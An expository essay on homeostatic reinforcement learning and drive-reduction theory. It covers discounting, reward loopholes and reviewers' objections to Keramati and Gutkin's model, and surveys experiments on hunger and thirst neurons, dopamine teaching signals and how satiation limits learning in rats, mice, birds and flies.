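When γ is 1, the charge (1 − γ)D(t+1) is zero, which leaves only the shaping. The total reward is then D(0) − D(T), so any two policies that leave the body in the same final state are equally good, even if one of them nearly starves the animal on the way. The 2014 paper compares the drive to height on a hill walk. The net change in height between the drop-off and pick-up points is the same whatever route the walker takes. The walker has a reason to go straight to the bottom and stay there only if early descents count for more, as they do when γ is below 1.

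In a task with a fixed end, an undiscounted agent can still learn to finish with a low drive, but it has no reason to lower the drive early. If the task also has other rewards, the drive can still guide the agent's early behaviour. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. An undiscounted learner with a drive is therefore like one that starts with low value estimates for hungry states, which experience gradually corrects.

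In a simulation in the 2014 paper, agents that did not discount future rewards (γ = 1) avoided extreme internal states, just as discounting agents did, although in theory they had no reason to. This may be because the policies come out equal only once the agents' value estimates are accurate, and agents that are still learning can prefer immediate relief.

A discount factor just below 1 avoids the problem, but it makes a short delay matter less. At γ = 0.99, the six bites are worth 35.5, almost as much as the single meal. This could weaken the case that satiating drives can train a system, because learning from them requires a high discount factor to bridge the gap between meals. The difficulty is reduced because (1 − γ) times the discounted sum is a weighted average of future drive, which covers a longer period as γ rises. A few extra hungry minutes hardly affect this average, but a constant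 drive of 36 still produces an average penalty of 36 for any γ below 1.

### Getting hungry has to cost something

The body constantly uses up food and water, and the formula counts each loss as negative reward. If the sum left out these losses, neither the ceiling nor the link to stability would hold.

Suppose a designer doesn't want to penalise the agent for getting hungry, and so replaces every negative reward with zero. An agent at its setpoint of 10 can then fast until it reaches 4, without penalty, and eat six units for a reward of 36. It can repeat this indefinitely, so its total reward has no limit. If it instead ate each unit as soon as it lost one, it would get 1 per bite, or 6 for the same amount of food. The agent therefore earns more by starving and then eating a lot at once. If it could, it might also gain by running in circles to burn energy faster, or by throwing away food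 it had already eaten.

With the full formula, fasting for six steps gives rewards of −1, −3, −5, −7, −9 and −11, which cancel the 36 from then eating everything at once. Discounting makes this cycle a net loss, worth about −6.1 at γ = 0.9, so an agent that can stay at its setpoint will do so.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found a similar loophole in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward whenever it headed towards the goal. Penalising it for riding away would have closed the loophole, just as a penalty for growing hunger does.

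To model overeating, the 2014 paper adds a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for each bite of very palatable food. If T is 4 in the example, the seventh bite gives a reward of 3 and the eighth gives 1, so the animal stops at 12 instead of 10. The paper describes this as a shift in the setpoint. But an animal that repeatedly loses a unit and eats it back also gains T each time, so its total reward no longer has a ceiling.

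### Objections from the reviewers

The journal eLife first rejected the 2014 paper *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, then accepted a revised version after an appeal. It published the reviews and replies, which contain some of the most pointed criticism of the theory.

One reviewer objected that the result follows from the definitions: if reward means getting closer to the setpoint, seeking reward will keep an animal near it. In response, the revised paper added the words "Within this framework" to its claim of a proof. The mathematics does go beyond the definitions, because it shows that seeking reward is not equivalent to staying near the setpoint without discounting, or when only relief counts as reward. But it can't establish that animals' rewards are reductions in drive. Sexual rewards, social rewards and novelty, for instance,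 lie outside the model.

The journal's editors asked how the theory could be right when people overeat and take drugs. The palatability bonus was a response to the question about overeating. It reproduces overeating, but it does so by adding a reward unrelated to need, so much of the editors' objection still holds.

Reviewers also objected to the free parameters. One, who had developed a competing account of self-regulation, called n, m and the discount factor arbitrary and thought they undermined the claim to describe optimal behaviour. Another suspected that fine-tuning had produced the results. The authors replied that the main patterns hold for a wide range of values. They had also set the parameters for the ethanol experiment using only its first eight days, and the model then predicted the later days. This answers the objection about tuning better than the one about arbitrariness, since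 the theory doesn't explain why an animal should have one exponent rather than another.

Keramati and Gutkin argued that animals need to discount the future because otherwise a change in body temperature from 37°C to 45°C and back would carry no net penalty. A reviewer objected that an animal dies at 45°C, so it has no return to discount, and that the growing uncertainty of the future is a more plausible reason for discounting. Keramati and Gutkin then withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

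They also added a simulation to show that an agent can learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. The agent starts 30 units from its setpoint with no prior knowledge and moves one unit up or down on each trial. It is unlikely to take many steps in a row away from the setpoint, and whenever it returns to a state, it has already learned that its last step outwards from there was penalized. One agent stayed within 40 units of its setpoint for a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, however, the largest deviation was 61 units, about twice the starting distance. No state in the simulation was fatal, so whether such an agent would survive depends on how far the fatal limit is from the setpoint. An animal that starts near its setpoint has a much better chance of surviving than one that starts far from it.

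The same reviewer called the "homeostatic space" a convenient fiction and doubted that the theory could be proved false. The reply to the first point was that a setpoint need not be a stored number. It can be the level at which opposing processes in the body balance, and the mathematics is the same. A list of predictions was added in reply to the second. In one, a lever delivers one gram of food per press for an hour, then an eighth of a gram per press. After the change, an animal that tries to stay close to its setpoint should wait for its usual interval, get far less food than it expected, and press in a rapid burst to make up the difference. An animal that simply eats whenever its level falls below a threshold should switch to a faster, steady rate with no burst.

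### Detours and moving setpoints

The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues loosens the model. The drive no longer has to follow one particular formula; it only has to be lowest at the setpoint and rise with distance from it. The review also covers in more depth how variables affect each other. During an infection, for example, body temperature rises above its setpoint, but this helps the immune system recover. An agent that minimizes its drive over a long period could learn to tolerate the fever, whereas one that considered only the next step would try to lower it.

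The original model keeps the setpoint fixed, which the 2014 paper lists as a limitation. Many physiologists think that the body adjusts its targets to meet expected demands, an idea called allostasis. Yoshida and colleagues allow for moving setpoints but point out that a fixed one can explain some behaviour that seems to require them. For example, the model reproduces the behaviour of rats that warmed themselves before an injection, as though they had raised their target temperature, while keeping that target fixed. Moving setpoints may be more useful for explaining addiction. The review describes a model of cocaine use in which a shifting setpoint leads to escalating intake and relapse.

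If the setpoint can move, the model has to specify whether the move itself affects reward. Suppose an animal is at its setpoint of 10 and the setpoint rises to 12. Its drive jumps from 0 to 4 although nothing in its body has changed. If the jump counts as a negative reward of 4, the reward for then eating two units only cancels it, and the ceiling on total reward still holds. If the jump doesn't count, every such rise in the setpoint lets the animal collect another 4 units of reward.

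Whether raising a setpoint reduces reward could matter a lot for money. Yoshida and colleagues cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as setpoints. Someone who reaches a goal and immediately sets a higher one has a bounded drive at every moment, but if raising the goal doesn't reduce their reward, the total reward from earning has no upper limit.

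## Which bodily signals teach an animal to eat and drink

The drive-reduction formula rewards an animal as its body approaches the setpoint, but the body's state changes slowly. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues, 2016) found that the concentration of thirsty mice's blood had not changed five minutes after they began to drink. By the time the water takes effect, a mouse may have groomed itself, explored its cage and lain down. A learning rule that credited whatever the mouse did just before the relief would then reinforce lying down instead of drinking.

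Either some earlier event stands in for the relief, or the brain can connect the relief to a drink that ended long before. There are four candidates for the event that does the teaching:

- the taste and feel of food or water in the mouth
- its arrival in the stomach and intestine
- the fall of hunger or thirst as a state of the brain
- the correction of the deficit in the blood and tissues

An ordinary meal includes all four, so experimenters have had to supply some of them without the others.

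### Saccharin, and milk put straight into the stomach

Sheffield and Roby (1950), in *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste*, gave hungry rats a solution of saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. The rats learned to turn towards the side of a T-shaped maze that had the saccharin, although drinking it did not meet their need for food. Hungry rats also drank more of it than fed rats did.

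This is a serious problem for Hull's claim that a need must diminish for learning to occur. Sheffield and Roby saw no decline in their rats' taste for saccharin, which is evidence against one possible defense of Hull, that sweetness is a conditioned reinforcer because the first sweet thing a rat tastes is its mother's milk. A conditioned reinforcer should lose its effect if food stops following it.

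Miller and Kessen (1952) ran the opposite test in *Reward Effects of Food via Stomach Fistula Compared with Those of Food via Mouth*. They fitted hungry rats with a tube into the stomach and trained them in a T-maze. For some rats, the correct turn brought milk through the tube and the wrong turn brought salt solution. For others, the correct turn led to milk in a dish. Both groups learned to choose the side with milk, but the rats that drank it learned faster.

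Milk in the stomach has no taste, so this result supports Hull. It doesn't show whether the rats learned from the arrival of milk in the gut, from a fall in hunger or from the nourishment itself. Drinking may have had an advantage because taste is itself a reward, or because milk that passes through the mouth reduces hunger sooner.

Hull's 1949 theory could also be consistent with the saccharin result if taste can reduce hunger. In that version, the stimulation that accompanies a need must diminish for an animal to learn, and a sweet drink might briefly reduce hunger without feeding the rat. Testing this requires a measure of hunger that doesn't depend on watching the animal eat, which recordings from neurons now provide.

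### Thirst that falls before the water arrives

Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the blood. Activating these neurons makes a mouse drink even when it has had plenty of water. Their activity rose after a night without water and began to fall with the first lick, well before the blood changed. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to baseline. When the researchers used light to silence the neurons in thirsty mice, the mice hardly drank, and they started again about two minutes after the light went off.

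Neither the sight of water nor several hundred licks at an empty bottle reduced the neurons' activity. Concentrated salt water at first reduced it as fast as pure water did, but the activity rose again after about a minute. The mouth seems to provide a quick estimate, which a slower signal, perhaps from the gullet or stomach, then corrects. Cold water reduced the activity more per lick than warm water, and a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth reduced it even without water. This may be why sucking ice relieves thirst so quickly.

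Eating has the opposite effect. When hungry mice started to eat, their thirst neurons became more active within minutes, before the meal had made their blood more concentrated. These neurons therefore respond both to how concentrated the blood is now and to the likely effect of what the animal is swallowing.

Hull's later theory required thirst to fall while the animal is still drinking, and the activity of these neurons does fall during drinking. Animals might therefore learn from the fall in thirst, but the recordings alone don't show that they do.

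### Is hunger an unpleasant signal that food turns off?

In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) studied AgRP neurons, the hunger neurons in the hypothalamus that fasting excites. Mice avoided having these neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Activating thirst neurons also taught mice to avoid things. The researchers concluded that hunger and thirst are unpleasant signals and that animals learn to like whatever reduces them.

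This is close to what Hull proposed in 1949, but the sight or smell of food reduces the activity of hunger neurons within seconds, often before the first bite. If hunger is already gone by then, it is unclear what makes the animal eat.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, found that activating these neurons increases eating even after the activation ends. They activated the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour without food, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of activation raised their intake in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour gap between the activation and the food weakened the effect only slightly. Activating thirst neurons for an hour beforehand had no effect on later drinking, so hunger and thirst may work differently.

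Chen and colleagues then let well-fed mice press a lever that turned their hunger neurons on for five seconds. Mice that had spent three nights with the lever and food pressed it vigorously, and kept pressing when there was no food. They should have left the lever alone if hunger is simply unpleasant. Mice that had spent those nights with the lever but no food hardly pressed it, so activity in hunger neurons isn't rewarding in itself. Chen and colleagues argue that this activity makes food more rewarding for a long time afterwards, and that the mice had learned to want it because food had been so good after it.

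In another test by Chen and colleagues, mice ate a calorie-free gel after half an hour of activation and came to prefer its flavour to one they had previously liked better. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that hunger enhances taste. But the theory that hunger is unpleasant predicts the same result, because the activation ended just as the gel arrived and the mice would have associated the gel with relief.

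A better test is whether mice will work to turn hunger off. Chen and colleagues activated the neurons continuously and gave mice a lever that stopped the activation for 20 seconds at a time. The mice did not learn to use it, and Betley's group had also found that mice would not work to end this activity. These results are evidence against the idea that a fall in hunger rewards any action that precedes it. They are compatible with a narrower claim, that the fall teaches an animal which flavours and places to prefer.

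Chen and colleagues suggest that hunger may be unpleasant while an animal is searching for food and may make the food more rewarding once the animal finds it. *Obesity*, a 2021 medical review, still describes the question as controversial and suggests that the effect may depend on whether food is available. The case for an unpleasant signal is stronger for thirst. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* concludes that animals drink to turn thirst off.

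### Dopamine in the mouth, the gut and the blood

If midbrain dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, the timing of their activity is a clue to what the animal learns from. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from these neurons in thirsty mice that were given water for five minutes. About 22% of the neurons became active as the mice licked. A larger group, 39%, became active after the bottle was gone, about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, which is roughly how long water takes to enter the blood.

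Salt water, which dehydrates, produced the early response but not the late one. Water delivered through a tube into the stomach produced the late response without any licking. When the researchers injected water or concentrated salt into the abdomen, the neurons' activity rose as the blood became more dilute and fell as it became more concentrated. The brain therefore has a dopamine signal that responds when the deficit itself is corrected.

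Mice can learn from this late signal. Medical Xpress' *Mouse study shows dopamine released in brain* (2022) describes a test in which mice drank from two differently coloured bottles of pure water. Whenever they drank from the second, the researchers put a little salt into their gut. The two drinks tasted the same and differed only in how well they rehydrated the mice. After several sessions, the mice preferred the first bottle. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after each drink, the mice did not learn the preference.

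With food, the signal from the gut arrives much sooner. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (2025), Grove, Hakimi and colleagues gave mice two flavoured drinks. Licking one sent glucose into the stomach through a tube, and licking the other sent water. In six days, the mice went from choosing the glucose flavour 35% of the time to 81%. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in other mice during training, those mice ended at 53%, hardly above where they had started. These mice could still learn to avoid a flavour followed by an injection that made them ill, so learning about poisons must use some other signal.

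Nutrients triggered dopamine release in part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about good and bad events, about 48 seconds after entering the stomach. The release was greater on the left side of the brain in both mice and humans. Artificially releasing dopamine there 20 seconds after a mouse tasted a calorie-free drink was enough to make the mouse prefer that flavour, but mice would not work for the release alone. Similarly, earlier experiments found that animals learn to lick a flavoured drink to get nutrients in the stomach, but do not learn to press a lever for them.

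Miller and Kessen's rats seem to be an exception, since they learned to turn left or right for milk they never tasted. They may have learned to prefer a place. The milk arrived while the rat was in one arm of the maze, and in experiments by Betley and colleagues, silencing hunger neurons while mice were in a particular place made them prefer that place. A lever press ends quickly and leaves no cue that lasts until the body detects the nutrients.

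Even the signal from the gut can be a poor guide to nourishment, as the sweet taste of saccharin is. Fructose supplies energy, but it released no dopamine in the amygdala because it doesn't activate the intestinal sensor that detects glucose. A modified form of glucose that activates the sensor did release dopamine, although the body can't use it as fuel.

Hunger and thirst also affect how strongly dopamine neurons respond. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues) found that many of the same neurons respond to signals for food and for water, and that the animal's current need determines the size of each response. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026) found that activity in hunger neurons increases the dopamine response to food but not to a drug or a non-food object,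 and that it doesn't raise dopamine without a stimulus. This fits the view of Chen and colleagues that hunger works largely by making food more rewarding.

An animal learns to eat and drink from more than one of the four candidate signals. Taste acts fast enough to reward an action such as pressing a lever. Signals from the gut and the blood arrive later, and mainly teach the animal which tastes to trust.

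### Taste as an estimate of the coming relief

Keramati and Gutkin had already built such a division of labour into their theory. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the reward depends on how much the animal expects, from taste and smell, that a mouthful will change its internal level:

r = D(h) − D(h + k̂)

Here h is the current level and k̂ is the estimated effect of the mouthful. The true effect, k, determines what then happens to the body. Evolution may have set the estimates, or the animal may learn them from experience.

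The paper tests this against an experiment with thirsty birds that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For some birds, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. They soon switched to it, then slowed down as their thirst eased. For the others, the same amount of water went straight into the stomach, and they showed no interest in the yellow key. In the model, water that an animal can't taste has an estimated effect of zero, so it brings no reward.

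The birds stopped pecking after the same total amount of water, however the experimenters divided it between mouth and stomach. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that taste determines the reward while the water itself determines satiation.

The recordings by Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that this separation is too strict, because water in the mouth reduces thirst before the body absorbs any of it. An animal needs some such mechanism to avoid taking too much. The animal in the earlier example has a level of 4 and a setpoint of 10, so it needs six one-unit bites. If it took one bite a minute, each bite took ten minutes to raise its level, and it judged its hunger only by that level, it would take about 15 bites. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this problem by letting the level change at once. A real animal has to keep a running estimate of what it has swallowed and correct it later, as the thirst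 neurons appear to do when the water turns out to be salty.

### Rewards that the need does not justify

Keramati and Gutkin attribute saccharin's reward to a mistaken estimate of how much it relieves hunger. In the same example, suppose a sip of saccharin tastes like one unit of food but supplies nothing. The estimated relief gives a reward of 36 − 25 = 11. The animal's level is still 4, so the next sip gives 11 again. Real food can bring this animal a total reward of 36 before it is full, whereas ten sips of saccharin bring 110. Total reward is limited only if the animal's level changes as much as the reward implies, so a false estimate removes the limit. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

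Experience could correct the error. If the animal halved its estimate after each disappointing sip, the rewards would fall from 11 to 5.75 to 2.9. Some evidence supports this. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues found that responses in the amygdala to licking sucralose, another calorie-free sweetener, faded within a session, while responses to sugar stayed the same. They also found that mice with silenced dopamine neurons ate familiar foods as usual, but ate less than other mice when a flavour first turned out to carry more calories than expected. This fits the idea that dopamine helps to update the estimate. But Sheffield and Roby's rats continued to like saccharin, so correction may be slow, or part of the value of sweetness may be innate and resist correction.

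A mistaken estimate of how nourishing food is cannot explain why a full animal goes on eating. An animal already at its setpoint would expect any mouthful that seems nourishing to take it past that point. If the animal is one unit short, a bite that tastes like one unit gives a reward of 1, but a rich bite that tastes like three units gives 1 − 4 = −3. In this model, overestimating the nourishment in rich food would make an animal stop sooner.

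That is why Keramati and Gutkin also needed the fixed bonus for palatable food. They base it on evidence that hunger only partly controls the pleasure of food. Drugs that stimulate opioid receptors in the brain's reward system make animals eat more, especially fatty food, while drugs that block such receptors make tasty food less pleasant to people. Stimulating the reward system can also make animals eat long after they have enough energy.

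Learning can also make an animal eat more than it needs. Chen and colleagues activated the hunger neurons of well-fed mice and then gave them pellets of an unfamiliar shape and texture. On later days, without activation, the mice still ate many more of these pellets than they had before. A single meal in a state of hunger had given the pellets a value that lasted when the mice were full, so this kind of overeating doesn't require rich food or a fault in the tongue. Ordinary experience with the pellets seems to prevent or remove the effect. It was gone after one night with the pellets freely available in the home cage, and mice that had them at home from the start never showed it.

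### Pleasure without an error to correct

In *Re SMTM*, Steven Byrnes objects more broadly to the idea that pleasure comes from correcting an error. The idea works well enough for someone who badly needs a toilet and finds one. Extending it to a beautiful view or a good joke requires supposing that the person had a shortage of views or laughter. Anyone can invent such a shortage for any pleasure after the fact, so the claim becomes true by definition. Byrnes instead describes pleasure as a signal that something good is happening. Correcting a bodily imbalance is one important case, which people have learned to call relief.

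The charge of circularity is weaker for food and water, because experimenters can measure the deficit without asking what the animal enjoys. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how concentrated the blood was, and Sheffield and Roby knew that saccharin contained no energy. The claim that reward is always the correction of a deficit can therefore be tested for food, and the saccharin result shows that it is false. Byrnes's objection holds for jokes and views, because nobody has proposed a deficit for them that can be measured in advance.

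Byrnes's own definition, by contrast, easily covers sweetness, relief and laughter, but it doesn't predict which events the brain will treat as good or explain why the same mouthful is better when the animal is hungry. The drive-reduction formula makes such predictions for food and water, and many are right.

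## How satiation limits what is learned

Under the drive-reduction formula, rewards weaken during a meal and then stop, which limits how much an animal can learn from food. A full animal also stops looking for food and may be less able to remember what it finds. Its level of hunger while learning can bias what it learns.

### How many rewarded trials fit into a day

In the long run, an animal can't eat more than it uses. This limits the number of food rewards it can earn:

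rewards per day = need that regrows in a day ÷ size of one reward

Skinner's trained rat ate about eight grams in 124 pellets, so each pellet weighed about 65 milligrams. If a rat needs 16 grams of food a day, it can earn about 250 pellets a day. A rat with free access to food would spread them over ten or twelve meals, so an hour at the lever might include only one meal of 23 pellets.

Laboratories get more trials per session by restricting food or water at other times. Hunger and thirst return no faster, but the animal starts the task with a whole day's appetite, which is how Skinner's rat could earn 124 pellets in an hour and a half. Laboratories also make each reward tiny, so a thirsty mouse that earns one millilitre of water in four-microlitre drops completes 250 rewarded trials. A third method is to reward only some responses. Skinner's rats pressed at high rates when they got a pellet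 every four minutes, or only 15 pellets an hour.

Smaller rewards can make it harder for an animal to learn how valuable a food is. In the earlier example, repairing a deficit of six units brings a total reward of 36, however the animal divides the food. Bites a quarter of the size give four times as many trials, each with a quarter of the reward on average. If random variation in the reward signal stays the same size, averaging over four times as many trials halves the variation, but the average reward is a quarter as large, so the animal's estimate of the food's value is half as clear. Small rewards work better when the animal has to learn which of two levers delivers a reward, because a tiny drop can show this as well as a large one.

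The limit matters more for tasks that require more trials. *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* (Okray and Waddell, 2025) reports that hungry fruit flies need only two minutes with a smell and some sugar to form a memory that lasts for days. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (Van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes an experiment in which 11 fish needed an average of 65 trials to learn a simple maze task. A limit of 250 trials a day would not hinder either task. A skill that required 10,000 rewarded attempts would take 40 days to learn at that rate, although the designer of a simulated agent could shorten this by making the agent's need return faster.

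### Small differences are hard to detect near the setpoint

Suppose a rat can choose between two foods, one that supplies 1 unit per bite and another that supplies 1.1. With the squared drive, a bite of k units at a deficit of x gives a reward of k(2x − k). At a deficit of 6, the two foods give rewards of 11 and 11.99. At a deficit of 1.5, they give 2 and 2.09. The difference in reward shrinks from 0.99 to 0.09, even though the foods haven't changed.

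This greatly increases the number of bites the rat needs to tell them apart. If each reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n bites has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the true difference, Δ, to be twice that, the rat needs

n = 8σ²/Δ²

bites of each food. With σ at 1, it needs about eight of each at a deficit of 6, and almost 1,000 of each at a deficit of 1.5. If it takes one bite at that smaller deficit in each of eleven daily meals, collecting them would take about six months.

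While food is plentiful, not knowing which food is richer hardly matters, because the rat loses only 0.09 per bite by choosing the wrong one. It matters if food becomes scarce, because the rat enters the shortage without knowing which food to choose.

The difficulty arises because the drive is almost flat near the setpoint. The looser version of the theory that Yoshida and colleagues describe would also allow a V-shaped drive, equal to the deficit. The richer food would then be worth 0.1 more per bite whenever the deficit is at least as large as the bite. But the last bite of a meal would be as rewarding as the first, which doesn't fit the evidence that hungrier rats work harder for the same food.

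### A full animal stops collecting experience

An animal learns about an action by taking it. In van Swieten and Bogacz's model, a simulated animal acts only if it expects some action to leave it better off. Otherwise it does not act, so it receives nothing and does not learn.

A mistaken low estimate of a food's value can last a long time. Suppose an animal first tries a new food when it is already at its setpoint, and a one-unit bite gives a reward of −1. If the animal keeps only one estimate of the food's value, that estimate is now negative. It may never try the food again and so never learn that the same bite gives a reward of 11 at a deficit of 6. Van Swieten and Bogacz add random noise to the choices in their simulations, so their simulated animals occasionally take an action they expect to be bad. A real animal would also need some reason to try the food again, or would have to do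 so by accident.

Hunger motivates the animal to act, but the hungrier it is, the more reward it loses by exploring. At a deficit of 6 and a discount factor of 0.9, the usual six-bite meal is worth about 31, so the animal loses about 3.1 if it spends one step looking elsewhere first. At a deficit of 1, the same delay loses it only 0.1. The animal therefore loses least by looking for a new source of food when it is only slightly hungry, but finding one then brings little immediate reward.

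Experimenters can largely rule out lost experience by delivering both the signal and the reward themselves, as in the comparison of hungry and recently fed dogs.

### Dopamine signals for salt

Salt is useful for such experiments because a rat that is short of sodium seeks out strong salt solution, while a rat with enough sodium finds it aversive. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) infused salt solution into rats' mouths while measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area that receives signals from midbrain dopamine neurons.

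*Parallels and Overlap*, a review from the same laboratory, describes the first part of the experiment, in which none of the rats had tasted the solution before. The solution triggered a burst of dopamine in rats that were short of sodium, but not in rats that had enough or had recovered from a shortage. The dopamine response therefore depended on the body's current need and required no previous experience. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, also found that a shortage of sodium changes how dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt.

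Unlike the response to the salt itself, the dopamine response to a cue that came before the salt had to be learned. Rats trained while short of sodium later showed a strong dopamine response to the cue, but only if they were short of sodium again during the test. Rats that had enough sodium during training did not respond to the cue even when the researchers later depleted their sodium, although they did respond to the salt. Cone and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons learn to respond to a cue only through long experience of an outcome that the animal finds rewarding.

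Van Swieten and Bogacz explain this by multiplying the prediction error by the animal's need. If m is the need, r the amount of salt and V the amount the rat expects, then

δ = m(r − V)
V ← V + αmδ

Need (m) scales both the error and the correction made from it, so the correction is proportional to m². The simulations set m at 2 for a depleted rat and 0.2 for one that is nearly balanced, so the depleted rat learns a hundred times faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trial closes 40% of the gap between V and r for the depleted rat, but only 0.4% for the other.

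After 50 trials with r at 0.5, the depleted rat expects 0.5 and the nearly balanced rat expects about 0.09. The model then gives these dopamine signals in the test:

| State in training | State in test | Signal to the cue, mV | Signal to the salt, m(r − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | Depleted | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Depleted | Nearly balanced | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Nearly balanced | Depleted | 0.18 | 0.82 |
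| Nearly balanced | Nearly balanced | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The pattern matches what Cone and colleagues measured. This isn't an independent test, because van Swieten and Bogacz proposed the formula partly to explain those measurements. But it does show that poor learning in a sated animal needn't involve a mechanism that blocks memory, since a small need may produce only a small error. The missing dopamine response doesn't prove that the balanced rats learned nothing, because rats with enough sodium can learn which flavour accompanies salt and seek it later when they need it.

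The model reduces the signal smoothly as the need shrinks, but in real animals the change may be abrupt. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, followed sodium-depleted rats during repeated infusions of salt. In rats that became sated, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before their behaviour changed. This happened only after they had received enough sodium to replace what depletion usually removes. With a weaker solution, the rats' interest in the salt did not fade during the session. For salt at least, the learning signal may stay near full strength until the animal has had enough, then almost disappear.

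### Failing to learn and failing to show it

A sated animal may perform badly on a test because it learned nothing, or because it learned but has no reason to act on what it learned. Experiments on fruit flies can separate these explanations because researchers can change the flies' hunger before training, before the test, or both. Researchers usually expose about 100 hungry flies to two smells, pairing one with sugar. The flies later choose between two arms of a T-shaped maze, each containing one of the smells.

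*A neural circuit mechanism integrating motivational state with memory expression in Drosophila* (Krashes, DasGupta and colleagues, 2009) describes how hunger affects whether flies use a memory they already have. Fed flies normally perform poorly when tested on their memory of a smell. When the researchers stimulated neurons that produce a hunger signal called neuropeptide F, fed flies behaved as though they remembered the smell. The signal acts on six dopamine neurons connected to the mushroom bodies, the part of a fly's brain that stores memories of smells. Blocking these six neurons also allowed fed flies to use the memory, so the neurons seem to suppress its use until the fly is hungry.

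Satiation can keep an animal from showing what it has learned. Okray and Waddell confirm that flies that eat their fill after training perform poorly, but that starving them again before the test restores their performance, so the memory was still there. They therefore warn researchers not to mistake a partly fed fly for one with a poor memory.

To find out whether satiation also prevents learning, researchers have to vary hunger during training and make all the animals equally hungry for the test. *Only hungry flies learn odor-sugar association*, a short note published with its data, reports an experiment in which some flies were hungry during training and others were full. Both groups then had access to food and were starved again before the test. Two days after training, the flies that had been hungry remembered the smell normally, while those that had been full showed no memory of it.

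By contrast, results from a single session are hard to interpret. *Classical Olfactory Conditioning in the Oriental Fruit Fly, Bactrocera dorsalis* reports how often flies extended their mouthparts in response to a smell that predicted a reward. After 18 hours without food, the response rate peaked at about 78%, while after one hour it stayed below 10% on almost every trial. The hungrier flies may have learned more, but they may also have been more inclined to extend their mouthparts at any possible sign of food.

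A full fly might have learned less because it ate less of the sugar, even if it was equally hungry at the test. Huetteroth, Perisse and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila*, avoided this problem by stimulating dopamine neurons directly instead of giving sugar. The flies had a heat-sensitive channel in selected neurons, so warming a fly for two minutes in the presence of a smell activated those neurons. In hungry flies, activating any of several groups of neurons could produce a memory that lasted at least 24 hours. Activating the groups associated with food produced no such memory in full flies.

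The researchers supplied the reward signal themselves, so neither eating less nor finding the sugar less rewarding explains the result. Huetteroth and colleagues conclude that hunger puts the brain in a state where nutrient signals can form lasting memories. This result is the best evidence that satiation can affect memory storage as well as reward.

Satiation doesn't cause a general loss of memory. Activating neurons that respond to sweet taste produced a short-term memory in both hungry and full flies. Activating a broader group of dopamine neurons produced a memory in full flies that lasted through seven days of unlimited food. Huetteroth and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons signal rewards other than food. A recently fed dog, which is slow to learn that a signal means food, might therefore have no trouble remembering something unrelated to food.

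### Full of one food and ready for another

Bousfield's cat was full of one mixture but still ate another. This is an example of sensory-specific satiety, the loss of appetite for one food but not for others.

Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. The dopamine response fell for whichever reward the rats had just consumed, and after they had filled up on food, the response to sugar solution increased. A rat that was full of one reward could therefore still receive a strong signal about the other.

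A drive-reduction model with a single need for energy doesn't predict this. If food and sugar both relieve the same deficit, filling up on one should reduce the reward for both. The model could give each flavour its own need, which recovers more slowly when the animal keeps eating the same thing, but it would then require a rule for which foods count as different. Thirst may also explain part of the rise for sugar solution, since the solution contains water and Zimmerman and colleagues found that eating activates thirst neurons.

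A rat that is tired of one food can keep earning rewards if it is offered another, so varying the food may give an experimenter more learning trials per session. But the rat can't gain energy without limit, so it may be less hungry the next day, which would offset some of the extra trials.

Memories tied to different needs are even more clearly separate. Okray and Waddell describe flies that learned, while both hungry and thirsty, to associate one smell with sugar and another with water. The flies later sought the sugar smell when hungry and the water smell when thirsty. Filling up on sugar would have kept them from acting on the sugar memory but not the water memory.

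### Why animals overvalue food they met when hungry

Satiation can also distort what animals learn. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, trained twelve wild-caught starlings to peck coloured keys for food. Each bird learned about one colour when it was hungry and the other after it had eaten, and earned the same number of identical food rewards from both. When the birds could choose between the two keys, they significantly preferred the one they had learned about when hungrier.

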